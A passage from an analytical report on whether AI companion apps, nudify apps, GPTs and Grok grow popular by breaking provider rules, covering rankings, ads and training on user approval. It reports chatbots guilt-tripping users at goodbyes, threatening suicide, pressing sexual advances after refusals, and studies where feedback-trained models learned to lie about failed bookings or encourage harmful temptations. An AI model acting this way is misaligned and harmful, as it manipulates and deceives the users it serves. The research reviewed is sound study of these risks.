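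Talkie shows that an app can commit serious violations and still be very popular, but it is much weaker evidence that the violations made it popular. The 70-minute average covers adults and children in two apps, including any who never saw a sexual or abusive message. Long use is also normal for such apps. According to Lee and Joseph, the average Character.AI user spent more than an hour a day there in October 2024.

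Popularity also makes violations easier to find. If one in a thousand Talkie users received an abusive message in a given month, that would be 11,000 people, enough to produce many alarming reports. A small app with a far higher rate might produce only a few, and journalists would have less reason to investigate it.

The parents' accounts don't settle whether the children wanted the conversations. Some teenagers probably went looking for romance or sex. Others may have opened a chat with a favourite character and been shocked by what it wrote, but stayed because they liked the rest of the story. MiniMax could have compared how often users returned after conversations with and without romantic or sexual messages. A better test would have been to tighten the filters for a random group of adults and see whether they used the app less. No results from either test are public.

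### When the user objects

Some people choose companion apps for sexual content. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. One man said he was drawn to the app Kindroid because, unlike Replika and Nomi, it would make explicit images. He was choosing a less restricted product, though not necessarily one that broke its provider's rules.

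Two women in the same study complained of sexual content they didn't want. One said that her companion turned every subject to sex, even when she asked it a factual question. When she argued with it about this, it told her that sexuality was part of its nature. The other was role-playing an ordinary dinner when her companion began to make advances. When she told it to stop, it apologised and then made them again.

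The second woman's companion also threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. She ended the relationship and told the researchers she was scared to try another. This is the clearest case in the study of a violation driving somebody away from AI companions. The first woman, however, was still with her companion after between one and two years. People can dislike part of a companion's behaviour and remain attached to the rest, much as students might keep using a homework GPT because it helps them with algebra.

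App reviews contain similar complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), searched 35,105 negative Google Play reviews of Replika and found 800 relevant to sexual harassment by the chatbot. Users described unsolicited advances that continued after they objected, and those who had wanted a friend or a form of therapy were particularly disappointed. These are about 2% of the negative reviews, but that isn't the share of users who had the experience, because most people never write a review and those who enjoyed the flirting had no reason to leave a bad one.

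The same behaviour may therefore attract one group and repel another. If a chatbot flirts with everyone, its total use will rise or fall depending on how many users wanted a lover rather than a friend. If the app let users set the pace, as Chen and Hiniker recommend, it could keep most of those who wanted a lover without losing those who wanted a friend. Demand for sexual role-play gives a company a reason to offer it, but no obvious reason to press it on people who have said no.

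### Why longer use can mean less satisfied users

Companion apps can increase use without pleasing their users. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script as a new user and then as a paying subscriber, while others studied the screen recordings. They noted 276 "dark patterns", design features that benefit the company at the user's expense.

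Three of the apps gave users virtual money for opening the app each day. Linky had slot machines and leaderboards, and put its daily rewards on its subscription page. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, users could raise the level of their relationship with a character to unlock features such as greater intimacy. HiWaifu and Paradot gave users virtual money for inviting friends. These features can increase time spent in the app and downloads whether or not the chatbot ever breaks a rule, so a popular app's violations may appear to explain popularity that its daily rewards produced.

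Linky was also by far the most sexual of the five apps, with 24 of the 32 instances of erotica or objectification that the team recorded. Its new user received unsolicited messages offering nude pictures, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a person or an AI had written them. Replika had no instances of erotica or objectification in this test. The apps also differ in their games and rewards, so comparing their popularity wouldn't isolate the effect of sexual content.

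The apps also discourage people from leaving. When the researchers told the chatbots they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's answer began, "Wait, please don't go!"

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbots often answered with guilt, neediness or a hint of something interesting that the user was about to miss. They then had adults in the United States chat with companions that did or didn't use these tactics. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

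A user who sends three more messages to protest a guilt trip counts as more engaged than one who leaves happily. Anger can also bring in money. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said her AI boyfriend would block her after arguments and she had to win him back, which used up her free messages and led to a request for payment.

A company that measures only minutes of use may therefore keep a feature that slowly drives users away. Suppose that 1,000 people use an app for 30 minutes a day and 10% of them leave each month. Pleading farewells raise daily use to 35 minutes per person but increase the monthly loss to 15%. If nobody new joins, total use changes as follows.

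| Time | Minutes a day without pleading | Minutes a day with pleading |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| After one month | 27,000 | 29,750 |
| After three months | 21,870 | 21,494 |
| After twelve months | 8,473 | 4,978 |

A test that ended after one month would favour pleading by about 10%. By the third month, the app would be slightly worse off, and after a year it would have lost roughly 40% of the use it could have had. Its average user would spend 35 minutes a day throughout, and that average might even rise if casual users left first.

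Real losses could be smaller than this, because people who say they want to leave often don't. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study decided to delete her companion app after an exam, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. Without records of who left and when, an app's daily minutes of use don't show whether its users are content or just find it hard to leave.

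## How rankings and recommendations turn use into exposure

Marketplaces tend to put popular products where more people will see them, so a small lead can become a large one. This helps a leading product just as much whether it follows its provider's rules or breaks them. The evidence suggests that rankings mostly amplify whatever people already use. But advertising and engagement-based feeds may reward a forbidden feature directly if it brings in more money or attention.

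### How a small lead grows

The feedback loop starts when people use a product, which raises its count of chats or downloads. The marketplace moves the product up a list because of that count. More people then try it because they look at the top of the list first, and the count rises again.

A hypothetical store lists products by total chats and carries two equally good homework tutors. By chance, Tutor A has 105 chats and Tutor B has 95. Of every 100 new users, 60 open whichever tutor is listed first and 40 open the other.

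| New chats | Tutor A | Tutor B | A's lead | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 95 | 10 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 165 | 135 | 30 | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 705 | 495 | 210 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 | 6,105 | 4,095 | 2,010 | 59.9% |

A's lead has grown from 10 chats to 2,010, although nobody thought A was better. A's share can't pass 60% in this example, because first place always brings the same 60 users.

A list with a cut-off can widen the gap between products much further. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's store showed the top 16 GPTs in each of seven categories. If every GPT gets 20 chats a day from searches and links, and a place on the list brings 50 more, the 16th GPT gains 2,100 chats in 30 days and the 17th gains 600, even if they started one chat apart. The detector-evasion tool that ranked 18th in Writing would have missed a list of that length by two places.

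A head start can also outweigh a real preference. If Tutor B writes whole essays and this wins over 5 more of every 100 new users, B gets 45 of them while ranked second. The compliant Tutor A gets 55, so its lead keeps growing. B would need to win over more than 10 extra users per 100 to catch up. If B had been ranked first, it would have gotten 65, and its popularity would have exaggerated how much users liked the essays.

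Stores can weaken this effect by ranking products on recent use instead of total use. Newcomers could then overtake old leaders more easily, although whichever product ranked first that week would still get extra exposure.

### How long leaders last in the GPT Store

Zhang and colleagues took weekly snapshots of the 500 most popular GPTs between March and August 2024. After nine weeks, 317 GPTs had appeared in every snapshot, and after 21 weeks 196 had, about two-fifths of the list. The top 1% of GPTs got 90% of daily use.

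A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the leading GPTs were simply better. The team appears to have ranked GPTs by their chat counts. If these were total chats, the leading GPTs would keep their places partly because a total cannot fall. The clearest test would be for OpenAI to move some GPTs up or down the list at random and see how their use changed.

Near-copies offer a rough way to check whether small leads grow, since their quality should be similar. On March 20, 2024, two GPTs with identical instructions ranked third and eighth in the same category, so something else, perhaps the name, the launch date or luck, had put one ahead. But small leads don't always grow. When the team searched the store for GPTs with the same names as popular ones and very similar descriptions, the chat counts differed by less than 100 in more than three-quarters of cases.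 Most GPTs never reach a ranked list, so the loop between use and exposure may never start for them.

Ratings probably add little to the loop. Zhang and colleagues found that GPTs with more chats had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.56), while Su's team found almost no relationship between the two. The results probably differ because Zhang's team counted unrated GPTs as having a rating of zero. More than 80% of GPTs had no ratings, and the team reported a correlation of 0.96 between a GPT's score and its number of ratings, which would be hard to get from rated GPTs alone. If the team did count unrated GPTs as zeros, the 0.56 correlation mainly reflects that heavily used GPTs are more likely to have a rating at all.

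### Apps that undress people in photographs

The mobile app stores have far larger audiences than the GPT Store. They also have a persistent problem with "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Apple's and Google's rules both ban these apps.

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, investigated Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. It published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* followed in April and covered search and advertising. For the third report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, the group searched from accounts it had set up for a fictional 13-year-old boy.

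| Report | Where the group looked | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches such as "nudify", and a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store, including 38 on both | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 20 of 49 on Google Play and 18 of 46 on the App Store | 483 million | $122 million |
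| October | First 15 results for 14 search terms | 135 across the two stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The downloads and revenue are estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic for each app as a whole, so they include people who downloaded a face-swap app to put a friend's face on a film star as well as people who made fake nudes. The October searches also included general terms such as "AI photo editor", which probably brought up mainstream apps with very large audiences, so the nearly eightfold jump from January doesn't mean that use grew by that much.

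Bodiva, the most explicit app described in January, offered one-tap templates for nudity and pornographic videos and had a little over 10,000 downloads. DreamFace, which promoted itself as a tool for talking avatars and dance videos, had more than 10 million. The comparison is rough because Bodiva had been out for less than a year, but it is still a good reason not to treat the downloads in the table as a measure of demand for fake nudes.

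The ability to undress people is also too common among these apps to explain why some succeed. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swap apps by hand. Of these, 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Since about seven in ten of the apps broke the rules, a top-ten list with seven rule-breakers would not be evidence that the ranking favours them.

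Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not designed to avoid this use and that neither developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. The developer of one app that ran on xAI's Grok told the Tech Transparency Project he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". As with essay-writing GPTs, the violation often comes from the base model, so rival apps are likely to share it.

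### Search, suggestions and advertising

The stores helped people find apps that the stores' own rules ban. About 40% of the apps in the April search results could undress a woman in a photo. These results don't show that the stores push such apps on people who hadn't thought of them, because a user who types "undress" has already decided what to look for.

The search results didn't always favour apps that would produce nudes. Grok came first in several April searches, although it blocked every attempt in the group's tests to undress someone. A few months earlier it had become notorious for undressing people, so its ranking may have reflected that reputation or its general popularity. DreamFace had also stopped producing nudes by April, but it still appeared in Google Play searches for face-swap and deepfake apps.

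In the app stores, Apple's search suggestions led to nine undressing apps and Google's to two. When the researchers typed "AI NS", for example, Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and several of the top ten results for that phrase were undressing apps. If the suggestions come from other people's searches, as they commonly do, they form another feedback loop, because each person who follows a suggestion makes the next person more likely to see it.

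Advertising promoted the apps most directly. In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for an undressing app. Two of the Google searches produced a carousel of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them blatantly pornographic. One sponsored result was Talkie, the companion app that Apple later removed.

Apple chooses which advertisements to show partly by relevance and partly by how much the advertiser bids. An app that earns more from each user can bid more and so gain exposure, even if few people use it. If an undressing app earns $3 per download and an ordinary photo editor earns $1, the undressing app can pay $2 to attract each new user and still profit, while the photo editor would lose money at that price. Revenue from the forbidden feature would then fund the advertising that gives the app its exposure.

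It's unclear whether undressing earns more than other features. The apps in the January report made about 17 cents per download, and those in the October report made about 71 cents. Since the October group probably included more mainstream apps, the figures aren't evidence that undressing is the most lucrative feature. Only the developers and the stores could say what users were paying for.

### Removals, commissions and replies

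The stores removed many of the apps after outsiders reported them. After the January report, Google removed 31 apps and Apple said it removed 28. After the April report, Apple removed 15 and Google removed 7.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). Eight were on the App Store and five on Google Play, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of them and was closing the developers' accounts (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026).

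In November, a Wired investigation found a network of more than 400 undressing apps and websites disguised as harmless tools. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

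Removing an app ends its exposure in the store, but not its use. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps removed during its October investigation still worked on phones that already had them. Both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake" on the group's teenage accounts, but the researchers still found the 135 apps with other search terms. Blocking a word makes banned apps harder to find for people who search for that word, but it doesn't change how a popular photo app that also undresses people ranks in other searches.

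Apple and Google take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps. Their share was therefore at most about $35 million of the $117 million in the January report, and about $1.2 billion of the $3.9 billion in the October report. The $3.9 billion is what the apps made, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives it as the two companies' own revenue. Both estimates of the companies' share are upper limits, partly because they cover spending on every feature over each app's lifetime. Chiu estimated that the companies had probably earned millions of dollars in commissions. Advertising income would be extra, and the companies haven't said how much they earned from it.

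Neither company told the Tech Transparency Project why its search had pointed to the apps or what it did with the money. In October, Apple said it prohibits undressing apps and removes developers who add such features after review, and it tightened its guidelines. Google said it had suspended the apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

Social media companies studied the link between forbidden content and attention before AI marketplaces existed. In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules. He said this was true wherever the company drew the line, and even when people later said they disliked the post. One of his examples was photos of people in revealing clothes. Facebook responded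 by showing posts to fewer people the closer the posts came to the line, so that creators would gain nothing by approaching it.

Zuckerberg illustrated the claim with a curve but didn't publish the data behind it. The curve covers provocative content only up to the point where it breaks Facebook's rules, because Facebook's policy was to remove posts that broke them. If chatbots follow the same pattern, the most engaging ones might flirt as much as their provider permits. Under a stricter rule, engagement would then peak at milder flirting, still close to the new limit.

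Engagement can also differ from what people say they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in early 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Participants rated posts chosen for them by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62% of those chosen by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Participants didn't prefer the ranking's political posts, although they liked its selection slightly better overall.

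This is stronger evidence than anything from the GPT Store, because the same people judged both sets of posts. When the team reordered the posts by users' stated preferences, there was less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but people might see more posts they already agreed with. The study shows that engagement can favour content people don't want, but not that it favours forbidden content, since most angry political posts break no rule.

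In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them. By December, the company reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos from recommendations had fallen by 70% on average, not counting channels they subscribed to. This figure doesn't show how many people found the same videos another way. But a marketplace that can identify rule-breaking products could probably reduce their use considerably by no longer recommending them.

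Rule-breaking is harder to identify in AI products than in videos. YouTube can examine a video before recommending it, and every viewer sees the same one. A chatbot writes something new for each user, so it might refuse one student's request for an essay and grant the next student's.

Another difference is that a feed chooses posts for people who haven't asked for anything in particular. When someone searches the GPT Store for "girlfriend", the ranking can only influence which girlfriend chatbot they open. A companion app that suggests new characters whenever someone opens it is closer to a feed, so Zuckerberg's pattern is more likely to apply there.

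### Image models, characters and agent add-ons

Sites such as Civitai let people share image models they have adapted for a particular style, person or subject. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models from eight such sites. Every model was advertised as offering something that the sites' policies forbid or restrict, and three-quarters offered sexual content. The models had an average of 8,801 downloads, and the most popular had 19 million.

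That average comes mostly from CivArchive, an archive of models from other sites, which accounts for about 92% of the downloads. Its 8,318 models average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 for the 10,678 models on Civitai. Yet all of CivArchive's models are copies, and more than two-thirds list Civitai as a source. The archive may have kept mainly popular models, but a fifteenfold gap suggests that the two sites count downloads differently. Wang and colleagues also count each version and each copy of a model separately. If CivArchive shows a model's total downloads on the page of every version, the same downloads enter the average several times, even if nobody faked any.

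Many of these models also break no rule on the site that hosts them. The team counted any model that at least one of seven sites' policies restricts. Only three of the seven sites restrict models for sexualised poses, the largest group at 17,499. Even a reliable average would lack a good comparison group, because the study's 5,001 harmless models came from the same searches, for words such as "NSFW" and "nudify".

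The figures for deepfakes have a similar problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as depicting a celebrity, with nearly 15 million downloads, or an average of roughly 440 each. But the count ends in December 2024, and Civitai didn't ban models of real people until May 2025, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The downloads therefore show demand for these models while the site allowed them.

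*Civiverse* (2024), a study of the prompts people used to make images on Civitai, comes closer to measuring selection because it tracked the share of pornographic content over time. That share rose as the site grew. Ranking may have contributed, but so may the stricter rules of rival services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly, which could have sent people who wanted pornography to Civitai.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) cites an earlier analysis which found that creators of abusive content on Civitai often become more prominent. Civitai also lets users offer payment for specific images or models. These requests are a useful sign of demand because users make them before the content exists, so its rank can't have influenced their choice.

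Removals seem to rarely interrupt the feedback loop in stores for custom chatbots and characters. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 products from six such stores, including the GPT Store and Character.AI, and found 15,996 that produced harmful content. Of the 5,462 products that disappeared over five months, only 132 appear to have been removed for breaking a policy, so a highly ranked harmful chatbot was more likely to be overtaken by a competitor than removed by a moderator.

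Fake downloads can bring an add-on real users by raising its rank. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless imitation of a malicious add-on to ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. O'Reilly then inflated its download count to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded add-on on the site. That rank led developers in seven countries to run it. None of them wanted a malicious add-on, so demand for rule-breaking did not contribute to its success.

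### Whether ranking favours the violation itself

Ranking products by use gives rule-breaking ones more exposure only if they already get more use. Among the GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, the compliant ones seem to have had slightly more chats, so this ranking would have given them slightly more exposure. It would have favoured rule-breakers among medical GPTs, because the most used were flagged most often.

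A marketplace can rank an app higher because it breaks the rules, if the forbidden feature raises whatever the marketplace ranks by. This is most likely in advertising, where an app that earns more from fake nudes can bid more for the top place than an ordinary photo editor with more users. Apple and Google already hold the bids and sales records, so they could check this by comparing what undressing apps and similar photo apps pay for each new user.

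## How builders and providers follow demand

Rankings can only promote existing products. Builders and providers decide what those products do, and they can see at least part of what users like. Training a model on users' approval changes how it behaves, mostly by making it warmer, but there is less evidence that it makes products break rules. The clearest case of a provider following demand is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which loosened its limits on sexual content while trying to make its chatbot Grok more popular. OpenAI, by contrast, paused its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT.

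### Three routes from demand to less-restricted products

Builders can copy whatever succeeds. A provider can train its model on users' approval or rewrite its rules to allow what people already do. These routes affect the number of rule-breaking products very differently. Suppose 100 romance chatbots run on one provider's model, and 10 of them break a rule against explicit scenes.

| Route | What happens | Rule-breakers afterwards |
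|---|---|---|
| Copying | Builders publish five copies of the explicit chatbots | 15 of 105 |
| Training on approval | The provider's new model is more willing, and 50 more chatbots start writing explicit scenes | 60 of 100 |
| Rewriting the rules | The provider permits explicit scenes between adults | 0 of 100 |

Only copying resembles Darwin's natural selection, because builders copy successful products more often. When a provider trains a model on user approval, it can change every product built on that model at once, including those whose builders did nothing. If the provider rewrites the rule, fewer products count as breaking it, even though no chatbot has changed.

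Copying is probably the least important of these in the GPT Store. Near-copies are common there, but the base model also gave forbidden answers to most of the test requests that rule-breaking GPTs failed. A builder could therefore get the same answers without copying anybody, and the provider's decisions matter more.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether a model becomes less honest when it learns to win over an audience. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales setting, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the election setting, it wrote a campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography. In the social media setting, it turned a news article into a post meant to get likes. The instructions always told the model to stay faithful to its source.

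The model wrote two versions of each text, and a simulated audience chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 audience members, using short character biographies. The published examples of these biographies are for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, and the other version is left out. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. For a single item, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

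L(text feedback) = L(rejection fine-tuning) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here *a* is the source material, *m₁* and *m₂* are the two versions, *tᵢ* is the comment from audience member *i*, and π is the probability the model gives to that comment. The weight λ was 1. The total is lower when the model predicts the comments better.

Finally, the trained models competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items in each setting, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

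| Setting | Model | Win rate over untrained version | Type of harm | Share of texts before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
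| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The best-known result is that a 7.5% boost in engagement for Qwen's social media posts came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is the margin by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%, not an increase in time spent or likes. The 188.6% is a rise from about 17 posts with disinformation in 1,024 to about 49.

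"Disinformation" here means any figure not in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This definition would miss an invented quotation without numbers, and it would include a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere.

The abstract's other headline figures combine results from different training methods or models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The matched results in the table still mostly show more harm after training. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

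### From simulated audiences to real markets

El and Zou tested one of their models, a trained Llama, on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to shoppers recruited online and kept the answers of the 38 who passed attention checks. These shoppers preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to its win rate with the simulated audience.

This is decent evidence that the model became more persuasive to real people, but not that dishonesty caused the improvement. At the rate in the table, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have misrepresented the product.

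The same arithmetic applies to the simulated results. Qwen's training added about 32 posts with invented figures. Even if each one raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would add only 16 wins in 1,024, or 1.6 of the 7.5 percentage points gained. The audience must have liked something else about the trained model's posts, perhaps a livelier style. In Sober's terms, this looks more like selection *of* disinformation than selection *for* it. If so, a company could probably filter out the invented figures and keep most of the extra engagement, although milder exaggeration that the check didn't catch may also have contributed.

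Training can also increase misrepresentation without making sales pitches more persuasive. Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, after rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches did no better than before (a win rate of 50.1%). The number of pitches with misrepresentation rose from roughly 9 to 15, so chance may explain much of the increase.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won, often by wider margins. Populism and misrepresentation again rose by nearly a fifth on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose by 9% on average, entirely because of one of the four combinations of model and training method.

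Buyers in real markets have other ways to punish dishonesty. Someone who buys a "silicone" watch case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, whereas the simulated shoppers never saw the product. *MemeEconomy* (2026) included some punishment in its simulation. Ten AI agents competed for karma, Reddit's points for popular posts, and harmful posts could be taken down. The top three places went to the agents that chose harmful content least often, and nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. But punishment did little to change how the middling agents behaved. Whether honesty wins in such simulations seems to depend largely on the penalties the designers build in.

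### Training on users' approval

Providers collect thumbs-ups, hearts and other signs of approval from their users, often at no extra cost. Concern about training on these signals predates the flattering GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI used such ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B over several rounds on ratings from simulated users.

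In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with the rest. In another setting, users asked for a flight or ticket, but the booking system failed without their knowing. The model learned to say the booking had gone through.

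Safeguards helped only partly. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the changes, because the models misbehaved only in particular situations. The team saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

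Those experiments show what a model can learn from bad feedback, but they don't measure how much of it real people give, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The team argues that a small minority of real users would be enough to have the same effect, and the 2% result makes that plausible.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the idea on real users of Meta's chatbot. People can put a heart on an answer, which they do about once per 1,000 messages. The team trained a scoring model to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained two versions of the chatbot using those scores and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a baseline, with at least a million prompts in each group.

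| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The chatbots became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began saying "bye" at odd moments, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

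The scoring model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Removing such examples from its training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to keep the chatbot's answers safe. The dislike of refusals seen in blind comparisons could get into a model this way. A provider that trained on hearts alone would teach its model to refuse less, even when the provider's own policy requires a refusal. But Meta's test measured safety in general and did not count violations of a usage policy.

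Two studies from late 2026 suggest that approval explains less of chatbots' flattery than people often assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The models flattered users about as much after learning from example answers as they did at the end of training. The next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the example answers may have come from chatbots trained on people's preferences, so approval could have had an earlier, indirect effect. The models also learned from fixed datasets, not from live ratings by their own users.

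Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied preference data directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. Much of that preference was reasonable because the user was right, but the gap grew to 23 points when the user made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims slightly more often. A provider that trains on votes from its most enthusiastic users may therefore get a more flattering model than one that asks a broader group of people.

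### How xAI loosened Grok's limits

xAI presented Grok as a less-restricted chatbot from the start. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it advertised that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems." Even so, Grok remained far less popular than ChatGPT.

In 2025, Musk began spending much more time at xAI. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that in meeting after meeting he championed a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, to avoid teaching the chatbot to produce it, but had dropped that advice by the summer. One worker on the image generator often saw requests to "undress"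 people and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

That summer, xAI also released Ani, an anime-style companion. In the website's source code, the Post found instructions for Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "always a little horny". Another companion was instructed to throw in a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. Meta's chatbot had learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with hearts, but a company that measures how many seconds users spend chatting has an incentive to keep them talking.

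The timing suggests that xAI loosened its limits to attract users, and several former employees saw it that way. Some of the Post's sources were anonymous, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions. The evidence is good on what xAI changed but weaker on whether the changes worked, because the report includes no internal figures showing that sexual content increased user active seconds.

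### The undressing images of January 2026

In December 2025, xAI let everyone on the social network X generate and edit images with Grok. Users soon asked it to put real women in tiny bikinis or sexual poses. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count in which the researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour. The two counts covered different periods and may have used different definitions.

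It is less clear how many of these images broke xAI's own rules. Its acceptable use policy forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. A picture of a real woman in a bikini could be abusive, and illegal in some countries, without clearly being pornographic. The Center's total included about 23,000 images that appeared to show children, and those are much clearer violations.

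The rules changed under pressure from governments and the public. Grok first limited image generation to paying users. X then said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. The same request could now break the rules in one country but not in another. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app. Musk said Grok would also allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" for users who turned on its adult settings.

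Permitting some nudity probably made the remaining rules harder to enforce. A model that refuses all nudity only has to detect nudity, while one that permits it for imaginary adults also has to determine whether the person is real and whether they are an adult. Virginia's lawsuit against Musk's companies makes the related argument that most major developers blocked their products from making any sexualised images, to avoid nonconsensual ones.

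Users also got around the new limits by describing scenes indirectly. In June, a Wired investigation found that people were still using Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

### Whether looser limits brought Grok more users

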